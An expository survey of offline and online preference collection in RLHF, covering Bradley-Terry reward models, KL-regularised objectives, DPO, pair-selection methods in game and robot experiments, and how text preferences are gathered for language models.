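# Offline and online preference collection in RLHF for language models

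## Preference labels, reward models and three meanings of "offline"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. It suits goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as a helpful tone or a good summary. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model, a network that scores each response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

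Early work on RLHF dealt mostly with control problems such as games and simulated robots, and the method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert describes the other parts as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. RLHF is used for tasks whose answers can't be checked this way.

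Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so the timing of collection matters. A project can gather every judgment before training starts, which researchers call "offline" collection, or keep asking people while the model changes, which they call "online" collection. Researchers also use these two words for something else, and understanding the difference requires some knowledge of how RLHF works.

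### From one comparison to a score

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model writes y when given the prompt x. The model defines this probability for every possible prompt and response, and in reinforcement learning π is called a policy. A policy chooses actions, such as moves in a game. In RLHF for language models, theorists usually treat the entire response as a single action.

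A preference label records a prompt, the responses a person saw, and the one they chose. Most projects show two responses. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed four in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF at OpenAI, so that labellers got more use out of reading each prompt. They had first tried asking for numerical ratings, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained ones, and experiments on synthetic tasks confirmed that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings.

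A single comparison gives the winner without the margin, and another person might have chosen differently. On four-way comparisons of sentiment and summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The usual way to get from such noisy results to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two scores:

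P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

σ is the logistic curve. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units. One point here equals about 174 Elo points, by the conversion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic, 2022).

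Bai and colleagues also checked the curve against data. They grouped pairs of responses by score difference and measured how often people preferred the higher-scored one. For a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, the match was very close. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly under-confident, meaning people preferred the higher-scored response a little more often than the formula predicted. Both checks used pairs of the same kind as the training data, so they don't show whether the curve holds for responses unlike any that people had judged.

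Because the model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, and the labels alone cannot determine how a score on one prompt compares with a score on another. The model also forces preferences into a consistent order. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. No set of scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although labellers with mixed tastes can produce one. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this restriction in *The Importance of Online Data* and accept it to keep their analysis simple, as does most work in the field.

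To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each label, with winner y₊ and loser y₋, the training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person made. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the winner leads by one point it is 0.31, and if the winner trails by one point it is 1.31. Each training step raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.27 when the winner led by one point and 0.73 when it trailed by one. A label that confirms a confident prediction therefore changes the model very little, which is one reason it matters which pairs people see.

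### From scores to a trained policy

The obvious next step is to train the policy to earn the highest score it can. The trouble is that the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Developers therefore add a cost for moving away from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The policy maximises

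J(π) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where both terms average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference did contributes log 10, or 2.3, to that average, and the constant β sets the price of each unit.

According to Ziegler and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and preserves variety in the output. In their style tasks, people judged only the style of a continuation, so the tasks also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

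Both averages are taken over the policy's own responses, so the standard procedure has to sample from the policy throughout training. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, the program subtracts the penalty for that response, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses.

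For any fixed reward, the policy that maximises J has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting the formula into the objective gives J = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π\*) for each prompt. The policy does not affect β log Z(x), and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes J.

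Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt with response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and B scores one point higher. The best policy then writes B 40% of the time with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.5, and 99.98% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty (small β) thus turns a modest lead in score into near-certainty, whether the lead reflects what people want or a mistake in the reward model.

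Z(x) sums over every text the model could write, so the formula is impossible to use directly. The standard procedure therefore approximates π\* by reinforcement learning.

### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around the sum. Take the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

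The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the term cancels. Put what is left into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π\*, and the result is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) )

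The policy now also serves as the reward model. Its implicit score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability before training. At the start the policy equals the reference, so every response has a score of zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then makes winners more likely relative to losers, giving the most weight to pairs in which the loser has the higher implicit score. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

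With β = 0.1, the policy must multiply the odds of the winner over the loser by e^10, about 22,000, to reach a 73% prediction. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, that is a change of about 5% per token.

DPO needs no sampling during training, which makes it much simpler and less computationally intensive than the procedure with PPO, but its loss is computed only on responses already in the dataset. The derivation proves that the two methods have the same optimal policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the labels determine the rewards, but not that they learn the same policy from a limited set of labels. According to Song and colleagues, that depends on coverage, meaning how well the labelled data represent the responses that the trained policy will produce.

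In the standard version of DPO, the reference policy generates pairs of responses and people label which one they prefer. In practice, developers like to reuse public datasets, whose responses often came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which brings its output distribution closer to the one that produced the data.

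### What a project can fix in advance

Either route involves three separate choices: when to ask for labels, where the behaviour shown to labellers comes from (text or, in robotics, short clips of movement), and which responses to use to update the policy. Each can be settled before training or left open, and authors have used "offline" when any one of them is settled in advance.

| Arrangement | Preference labels | Behaviour shown to labellers | Responses that update the policy |
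| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on a downloaded dataset | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed (the same stored pairs) |
| Frozen reward model with fresh responses | Fixed | Fixed | Sampled from the current policy |
| Pool-based querying | Requested during learning | Fixed collection | Usually the same fixed collection |
| Continuous labelling | Requested during training | Sampled from the current policy | Sampled from the current policy |

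The frozen reward model causes confusion most often. People finish labelling before policy training begins, yet the policy keeps learning from text that nobody has seen before. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains why this differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. A program that tries a new move in a game gets the true result, whereas a language model that tries a new response gets a prediction from a reward model trained on the same labels that DPO would have used. The new responses add no information about what people want, though training on them may make better use of the existing labels.

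In pool-based querying, the behaviour data is fixed but the labels are collected during learning. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, start from recordings of a robot or simulated vehicle. Their algorithm picks two clips, asks a person which is better, updates its estimate of the reward and picks the next pair. The policy then learns from the recordings alone. "Offline" here means that the robot makes no new trials, which could be slow or unsafe, but the questions the person answers still depend on earlier answers. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works the same way and updates its models after every label. A language-model project could do the same if it had a large store of response pairs but could afford to label only some of them.

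There are many settings between everything fixed and nothing fixed. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares three schedules for collecting labels. In the offline schedule, all labels are for responses from the initial policy. In the periodic schedule, the researchers collect 400 batches of 64 labels, train a new reward model and policy on everything gathered so far, and use that policy to generate the next 25,600 response pairs. In the online schedule, the reward model and the policy both change after every 64 labels. Older projects updated their models at different rates. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, while Bai and colleagues deployed updated models to their labellers roughly once a week for about five weeks.

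In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a study led from Meta, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also move from offline to online in steps, but they do so by varying how often the copy of the model that writes the training responses receives the latest weights: after every update, after every 5, 10 or 100, or never. For open-ended requests, an existing reward model scores all the responses, so the fully offline and fully online settings use the same number of human labels.

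### Two questions behind the word "online"

So "online" has at least two current uses. Tang et al., Song et al. and Lanchantin et al. call a method online if the policy learns from responses it has just generated, however old the labels are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses "online DPO" in this sense. The current policy generates several responses, a reward model ranks them, and the best and worst form a new pair for the DPO loss.

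Others apply "offline" to the labels. Ziegler and colleagues already used it for human data collection in 2019. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define RLHF as offline when only a pre-collected preference dataset is available, and online when a project can collect more labels adaptively. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, distinguish the two by whether annotators are available during training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) similarly uses "online" for feedback that arrives during training.

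The two uses of "offline" conflict in Asghari and colleagues. Their offline baseline trains a reward model once, freezes it, and then improves the policy on pairs of responses that the current policy generates. Tang and colleagues would call that an online method, yet Asghari and colleagues cite them for the advantage of online over offline methods. Tang and colleagues compared fresh responses with stored ones, whereas this baseline and the methods it is compared with all use fresh responses. The earlier comparison is therefore not evidence about whether to keep collecting labels during training.

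The two questions come up at different points in planning a project, and a result on one may not settle the other. A team that already has a dataset and no money for more labels can still choose between stored and fresh responses. Fresh responses take more compute, because the policy has to generate them and a reward model has to score them. A team with money left for labels has to decide whether to spend it all now or save some for labeling responses from later versions of the policy. Saving some means keeping annotators available and updating the reward model as new labels come in.

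Automated labellers make the boundary harder to see. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a method in which a language model picks the better of two responses from the current policy at every training step, because human labels would cost too much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses the same arrangement to study which pairs to label. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Xiong, Dong and colleagues run three rounds of DPO in which an existing reward model, UltraRM-13B, labels each new set of responses. Mechanically, all three labellers are frozen networks that judge new text, like the frozen reward model in the table.

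The cases differ in the role the network plays in the experiment. Asghari and colleagues use a large model, trained on real human feedback, as a simulated labeller. A smaller reward model learns from the large model only through its choices, and every choice counts against the label budget, so the experiment estimates what new human labels would achieve. If the labelling network is instead the reward model that a project trained on its only human labels, the labels it produces add no information to the human ones, however many it produces. The rounds in Xiong and colleagues can be read as either a simulation of new human labels or further use of an existing reward model.

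Some authors avoid the problem by using a second pair of terms. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) calls training "on-policy" when the latest version of the model wrote the responses, and treats "online" and "offline" as a separate distinction. Plainer names also work. Labels can be called offline, periodic or online, depending on whether people give their judgments all before policy training, in rounds, or continuously. Responses can be called stored or fresh, depending on where the policy's training text comes from. In these terms, DPO on a downloaded dataset uses offline labels and stored responses. Tang and colleagues keep the labels offline and compare stored with fresh responses. The baseline in Asghari and colleagues uses offline labels and fresh responses.

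## Experiments in games and simulated robots

Games and simulated robots are convenient for studying preference labels because the tasks already have a score. Researchers can hide the score from the learning algorithm, train the policy on comparisons alone, and then use the score to check what it learned. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), at OpenAI and DeepMind, did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They collected labels throughout training and also tested collecting them all at the start.

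In these tasks the policy picks an action many times per second, and the reward model scores each moment. A clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments, and the Bradley–Terry model compares these sums.

### Three processes running at once

The method of Christiano and colleagues has three processes that run side by side, without waiting for each other:

1. The policy plays the game or moves the robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
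2. A program selects pairs of clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons made so far, and the policy starts using the updated scores.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The person could choose a clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds per answer on average, so an experiment needed 30 minutes to five hours of human time. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. The researchers chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

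Christiano and colleagues made one change to the Bradley–Terry model: they assumed that 10% of answers are random, which caps any predicted probability at 95%. In the standard model, a large enough difference in score makes the outcome practically certain, but people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious.

The program chose which pairs to show using three reward models, each trained on a different random resample of the labels. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. This method, selection by ensemble disagreement, is based on the idea that a label adds little information if all the models already predict it.

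The program requested labels more often early in training than later. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels were for clips of an untrained policy, and the labelling rate fell to half its initial value after two million time steps. On Atari games, 500 of the 5,500 labels were for untrained play. The schedule was a compromise between making the reward model usable from the start and keeping it up to date as the policy reached new situations.

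With 700 human labels per task, the policies nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 labels from a simulated labeller, which always preferred the clip with the higher true score, they did slightly better than policies trained on the true score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward guided training better because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high score.

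Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. In BeamRider and Pong, training on 3,300 simulated labels matched or came close to training on the game score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the policy improved a lot but never matched one trained on the game score. Human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. In Q\*bert, the policy trained on human labels never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than training on the game score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Each of these human results comes from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

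The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, a behaviour for which no score existed. The robot learned from 900 comparisons, which one team member made in less than an hour.

### What happened when all the labels came first

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, using the simulated labeller. In one test, they trained the reward model only on labels from the beginning of training, and the results were poor. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves.

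The likely reason is that an untrained Pong player misses most balls and almost never wins a point. Clips of such play can teach a reward model that missing the ball is bad, but they contain few examples of scoring. Once the policy could return every ball, it faced situations that the early labels hardly covered, and there were no new labels to correct the reward model.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training, not just before it. Their experiment supports this for a policy trained from scratch, which is the hardest case for offline labels because the early clips all showed near-random behaviour and the policy then changed about as much as a policy can. They did not test offline labels on clips from players of many skill levels, which would have covered more of the game.

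A weakness of labelling during training is that the learned reward may fail to train a new policy from scratch. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) warns that researchers can miss this problem because they usually judge a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. The good results above are therefore evidence about a policy and a reward model that developed together, and a team that wants to reuse the reward model would have to test it separately.

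### Why disagreement can pick the wrong pairs

Christiano and colleagues also tested random selection in place of selection by disagreement. They report that using disagreement made performance worse on some tasks, and they call the method a crude approximation to asking the most valuable question. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) dropped selection by disagreement. It had not improved on random selection, and training several reward models slowed down the updates.

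Ibarz and colleagues gained much more by changing the behaviour that people saw. They first trained the policy to imitate recordings of human players. In Q\*bert, a policy with this start and 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no recordings. No method of choosing pairs can help if none of the available clips shows behaviour worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play gets almost nowhere, labels alone produced no progress.

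In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the weak results of disagreement. They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal, and tracked where it went and which clips of its past behaviour each method selected. Random selection and disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current policy no longer visited. Labels on such clips may improve the reward model on average over the whole square, but they do little to guide the policy's next steps.

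Their remedy is to select only from the agent's most recent behaviour, which in existing software only requires keeping a shorter history. In the square, this led to much faster learning with the same number of labels. On simulated walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues also tried taking 20% or 50% of the questions from the full history, in case older clips revealed something useful, and performance fell. Like the Pong failure, these results suggest that labels help most when they describe the policy's current behaviour, which labels from before training can't do for long.

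### Asking about recorded behaviour

If the policy can't make new trials, people can only label recordings. Shin and colleagues call their version of pool-based querying OPRL (offline preference-based reward learning). It starts with active labelling, then trains a policy on the relabelled recordings.

In the labelling stage, they cut the recordings into clips and pair them at random to form a pool. For a small maze, in which a ball has to reach a target, they begin with labels on five random pairs and train seven reward models that differ only in their random starting weights. In each later round they search the pool for the most valuable pair, ask for a label, and train the models again. They compare two measures of value:

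- **Disagreement.** If a fraction p of the models predict that the first clip wins, the value of the pair is p(1 − p). This is zero when all the models agree and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly.
- **Information gain.** This is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the models' average prediction, minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. It is large when the models make confident predictions that contradict each other.

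Suppose one model gives the first clip a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%. They predict different winners, so disagreement is at its maximum of 0.25, even though both predictions are close to a coin toss. The information gain is almost zero. If the predictions are 95% and 5%, disagreement is still 0.25, but the information gain rises to 0.49. In principle, information gain is therefore better at separating pairs that get confident, opposing predictions from pairs that are simply close.

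After the last question, the reward model scores every step in the recordings (about a million steps in the maze). An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the scored recordings. Shin and colleagues mainly use advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to more reward than usual.

### Benchmarks that hardly need a reward

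Before testing this method, Shin and colleagues ran a control that affects how to interpret much of the work in this area. On 17 standard benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning, they replaced the true reward with either zero or a constant. On many of them, the resulting policy did about as well as one trained with the true reward. For example, policies trained on medium-quality recordings of a simulated running robot scored 4,096 with the true reward, 3,984 with a constant and 3,898 with zero.

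This happens because AWR weights each recorded action by exp(A/β), where A is how much better than expected the outcome was. If every reward is zero, then A is always zero, every weight is one, and the algorithm copies the recordings, which works well if they show good behaviour. A constant reward can also carry information about the task. For example, if an episode ends when the robot falls over, a longer episode collects more reward. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tests for a similar reason.

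*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same effect with another algorithm and with worse rewards, including random numbers and the true reward with its sign reversed. It attributes the effect to offline algorithms avoiding situations missing from the data, whatever the reward. If the recordings mostly show a robot staying upright, a policy that sticks to familiar situations will tend to keep the robot upright too.

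A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned anything from the preference labels. Shin and colleagues kept the five tasks on which the best uninformative alternative lost at least 20% by their measure: two mazes, a running robot with recordings of random movement, a traffic simulation and a robot kitchen. Which tasks meet this threshold depends on the algorithm. On another set of running-robot recordings, the loss was 5% with AWR but 80% with conservative Q-learning (CQL).

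### How much the choice of pairs helped

A simulated labeller answered the questions on these five tasks. The scores below are averages over three runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
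| Running robot, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

The most striking result is from the small maze, where Shin and colleagues write that 15 labels, five random and ten selected, brought the policy close to the one trained on a million true rewards. The caption of their results table gives five rounds of selection for this maze, which would make ten labels in total.

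The case for selecting by disagreement rather than at random is weaker than the paper suggests. Its discussion reports that disagreement beat random selection on all five tasks, but its table shows disagreement losing on traffic merging, 89.0 to 110.1, and its section on that task describes random selection as the best.

The runs were also unstable, which the averages don't show. In an appendix, Shin and colleagues recalculate the scores with a statistic that gives two thirds of the weight to the middle run of the three. Disagreement's lead over random selection, originally 15 points on both mazes, then shrinks to 7 on the small maze and less than 1 on the medium maze. Much of the original gap seems to have come from an occasional bad run with random pairs. When they switched from AWR to CQL, disagreement did worse than random selection on both mazes, scoring 54.8 against 87.0 on the small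 one.

For traffic merging, Shin and colleagues also measured how often each reward model predicted the right winner on pairs it had not seen. After ten rounds, the model trained on disagreement pairs was right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for the model trained on random pairs, but it produced the worse policy. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that a reward model can be more accurate over the data as a whole and still be less useful for finding a good policy.

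### New behaviour from old recordings

The best evidence that the policy learned from the labels comes from tasks that the recordings did not show. In one, the recordings contained only trips between random points in an open maze, and one of the researchers gave labels favouring counter-clockwise movement. The policy learned to circle the maze indefinitely by joining pieces of different trips, although no recording contained a complete circuit. Copying the recordings could not have produced this behaviour, so the trivial-reward problem doesn't arise here.

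Shin and colleagues found a similar result with a pole on a moving cart. In 1,000 recordings of random movement, the pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 time steps. A policy trained on preferences for balancing kept it balanced and in view for 111. Another policy, trained on the same recordings with different preferences, kept the pole spinning counter-clockwise for 190 steps, up from 72 in the recordings.

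In a small study, six people also gave 100 labels each for the medium maze. The researchers then trained policies on 15 of each person's labels, selected at random or by one of the active methods. The average raw score was 119.8 with random selection and 117.3 with disagreement, compared with 134.6 for the true reward. When the researchers pooled all 600 labels and again selected 15, the two methods scored almost the same, at 122.5 and 122.6. All six people also succeeded in teaching the circling behaviour.

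For comparison, a policy with zero reward scored 34.5 in this maze, so a few labels from ordinary people clearly worked. Choosing pairs by disagreement did not help. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the pool of only 100 pairs, which left little to choose from. That is plausible, but an experiment with six people and one maze is too small to show whether it is correct.

### Choosing pairs that matter to the policy

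Later work on recorded behaviour also selects pairs, but does so to reduce uncertainty about which policy is best. This may require very little knowledge of the reward in bad situations.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that asks people to compare runs from a learned simulator. It first trains a model on recorded behaviour to predict what happens after each action. It also keeps an ensemble of reward models, and for each one it finds the policy that would be best if that reward model were right. It runs these candidate policies in the simulator and asks about the pair of runs whose outcome is most uncertain. People therefore compare behaviour that might be optimal, even if nobody recorded it.

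The simulator can be wrong, especially about situations that are rare in the recordings. Sim-OPRL therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever its ensemble of simulators disagrees, which keeps both the questions and the final policy close to situations the recordings cover well. Within those limits, it looks for questions that reduce uncertainty about what people want. Without the penalty, performance dropped in a small test problem.

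Pace and colleagues counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible policy on a 100-point scale:

| Task | Recorded clips, random | Recorded clips, disagreement | Learned simulator | Real environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small test problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
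| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The last column shows an online method that can try out policies in the real environment (here, the original simulation). In the sepsis task, which simulates patients with a dangerous reaction to infection, this method needed a third as many labels as the learned simulator and about a ninth as many as disagreement-based selection from recorded clips. Some of this advantage comes from learning more about the environment, not only from better questions about fresher clips. Disagreement-based selection clearly beat random selection on most of these tasks, unlike in several of the experiments above.

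The theory also describes a tradeoff between recordings and labels. Let ε be the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, and ε_T the shortfall that would remain even with the true reward, because the recordings are incomplete. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². If ε is 20 points and ε_T is 10, the project needs enough labels to bring the remaining error below 10. If ε_T is 15, the remaining error must be below 5, which takes about four times as many labels. If ε_T is more than 20, the guarantee no longer applies, however many labels the project collects. In experiments on the small test problem, the number of labels needed likewise rose when the recordings were few or showed poor behaviour.

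OPRIDE, the 2026 method of Yang and colleagues, pursues the same goal without simulating anything. For each reward model, it trains a value function that estimates the total future reward from a given situation. It then selects the recorded pair of clips for which the estimated gap in value differs most between two of these functions. If one function scores the first clip five points higher and another scores the second clip one point higher, the difference is six points.

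Yang and colleagues use an example to explain how this differs from ordinary disagreement. Two moves have very uncertain immediate rewards and lead to a dead end. Two other moves have a known reward of zero but lead somewhere valuable. A method that selects queries by reward uncertainty will query the dead-end moves, although no good policy would go there and the answer can't change what the agent should do.

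In tests with only ten labels per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, against 30.4 for OPRL with disagreement. On six tasks with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the averages were 56.8 and 27.1. An older method also designed to gain information about the best policy came much closer to OPRIDE, averaging 57.0 on the arm tasks and 52.8 on the maze tasks.

OPRIDE also discounts future rewards sharply where the value estimates vary most, so that the policy isn't optimized for large but doubtful ones. To isolate the effect of pair selection, Yang and colleagues kept this discounting and varied only the selection rule. Over seven robot-arm tasks, scores averaged 58 for random selection, 57 for disagreement and 83 for OPRIDE's own rule. In a peg-insertion task, they were 14, 10 and 79. This is fairly direct evidence that disagreement was the wrong criterion with so few labels,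 and that a better one existed.

Yang and colleagues also ran the trivial-reward control. On a pushing task, a reward of zero scored 57.5, nearly as much as OPRIDE's 59.1 and far more than OPRL's 10.6. OPRL scored lower than the zero reward on six of the seven tasks in the control. With ten badly chosen labels, the learned reward seems to have been worse than none, so doubling OPRL's score is less impressive than it sounds. OPRIDE beat the zero reward on all seven tasks, in some cases by a wide margin, such as 78.5 to 29.0 on a sweeping task. The zero-reward scores should be treated with some caution, because Yang and colleagues elsewhere report a score of only 1.2 for plain imitation on the pushing task.

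On a hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50 with 10 labels, 76 with 20, 79 with 30 and 80 with 100. Labels beyond the first 20 added little because the recordings already contain most of what the policy needs, and the labels are needed only to identify which parts are good.

Most of these offline results depend on simulated labellers, which never make mistakes or change their answers. Yang and colleagues ran one larger test with people, in which 15 experienced players each compared 50 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games. In Breakout, OPRIDE scored 257 and OPRL scored 126. In Pong, OPRIDE scored 17.8 and OPRL scored 9.6. Because OPRIDE also discounts doubtful rewards, these scores don't show how much of the gain came from asking people better questions.

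## How preferences are collected for language models

In most of the experiments above, a simulated labeller compared short clips of movement. Collecting preferences about text takes more preparation. A project needs prompts, a model has to write at least two responses to each one, and a person has to read everything before choosing. Decisions at each step determine which text the reward model is trained on.

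### Choosing the prompts and responses

For a narrow task, prompts can come from an existing collection. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries, and kept 123,169 after filtering. A general assistant has to handle more varied requests. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI mostly used requests that customers had entered on a web page for testing earlier versions of the model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI took at most 200 prompts per user and screened them for personal information. Labellers wrote the first prompts themselves, because users of the older GPT-3 models seldom phrased their requests as instructions.

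InstructGPT's labellers had to guess what an unknown customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear. Bai and colleagues instead asked labellers to chat with the model about any topic, so the person judging a response had also written the request. Meta did the same for its Llama 2 models, with annotators starting on fairly simple prompts and moving on to harder ones (*Llama 2*, 2023). The drawback is that paid workers may ask for different things than ordinary users do.

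The two responses can come from one model or from two. Samples from a single model are often alike, so Meta took each pair from two variants of Llama 2 and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Stiennon and colleagues paired summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, other baselines and the original human writers. For about a third of their data, Bai and colleagues generated a larger set of responses, most often 16, and used an early reward model to select which to show.

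The source of a pair affects how reliable its label is. An appendix to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that the least proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on pairs from a single policy trained by reinforcement learning. The most proficient labellers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a person. Researchers also agreed with each other least often on pairs from a single trained policy. The pairs that best show how the current policy behaves are therefore among the hardest to judge.

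### What the labeller sees

In the interface that Bai and colleagues built, the labeller typed a message and saw two responses side by side. The labeller picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

The question labellers are asked also affects which behaviour the data covers. In a separate task, labellers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of two, which pushed the conversation further in a bad direction. This was useful for finding weaknesses, but the model could learn little from the data after the first turn about how to reply well to a harmful request. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who showed any sign of distress. Bai and colleagues advise other projects to ask labellers for the better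 response in this task too.

Some interfaces also record how strong a preference is. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons with the weakest rating and otherwise ignored strength. Annotators for *Llama 2* chose between "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better or unsure", and Meta added a margin m to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) − m )

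One version set the margin m to 1 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". With m = 1, a preferred response that scores one point higher than the other has a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 under the standard formula, so training pushes the scores further apart. Average accuracy on helpfulness pairs rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

Other projects asked for more than one comparison per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four responses, which requires an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

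P(response b chosen) = exp(r_b) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄) )

A response that scores one point higher than each of the other three wins 48% of the time under this formula. The choice shows that the winner beat the other three, but not how those three rank against each other.

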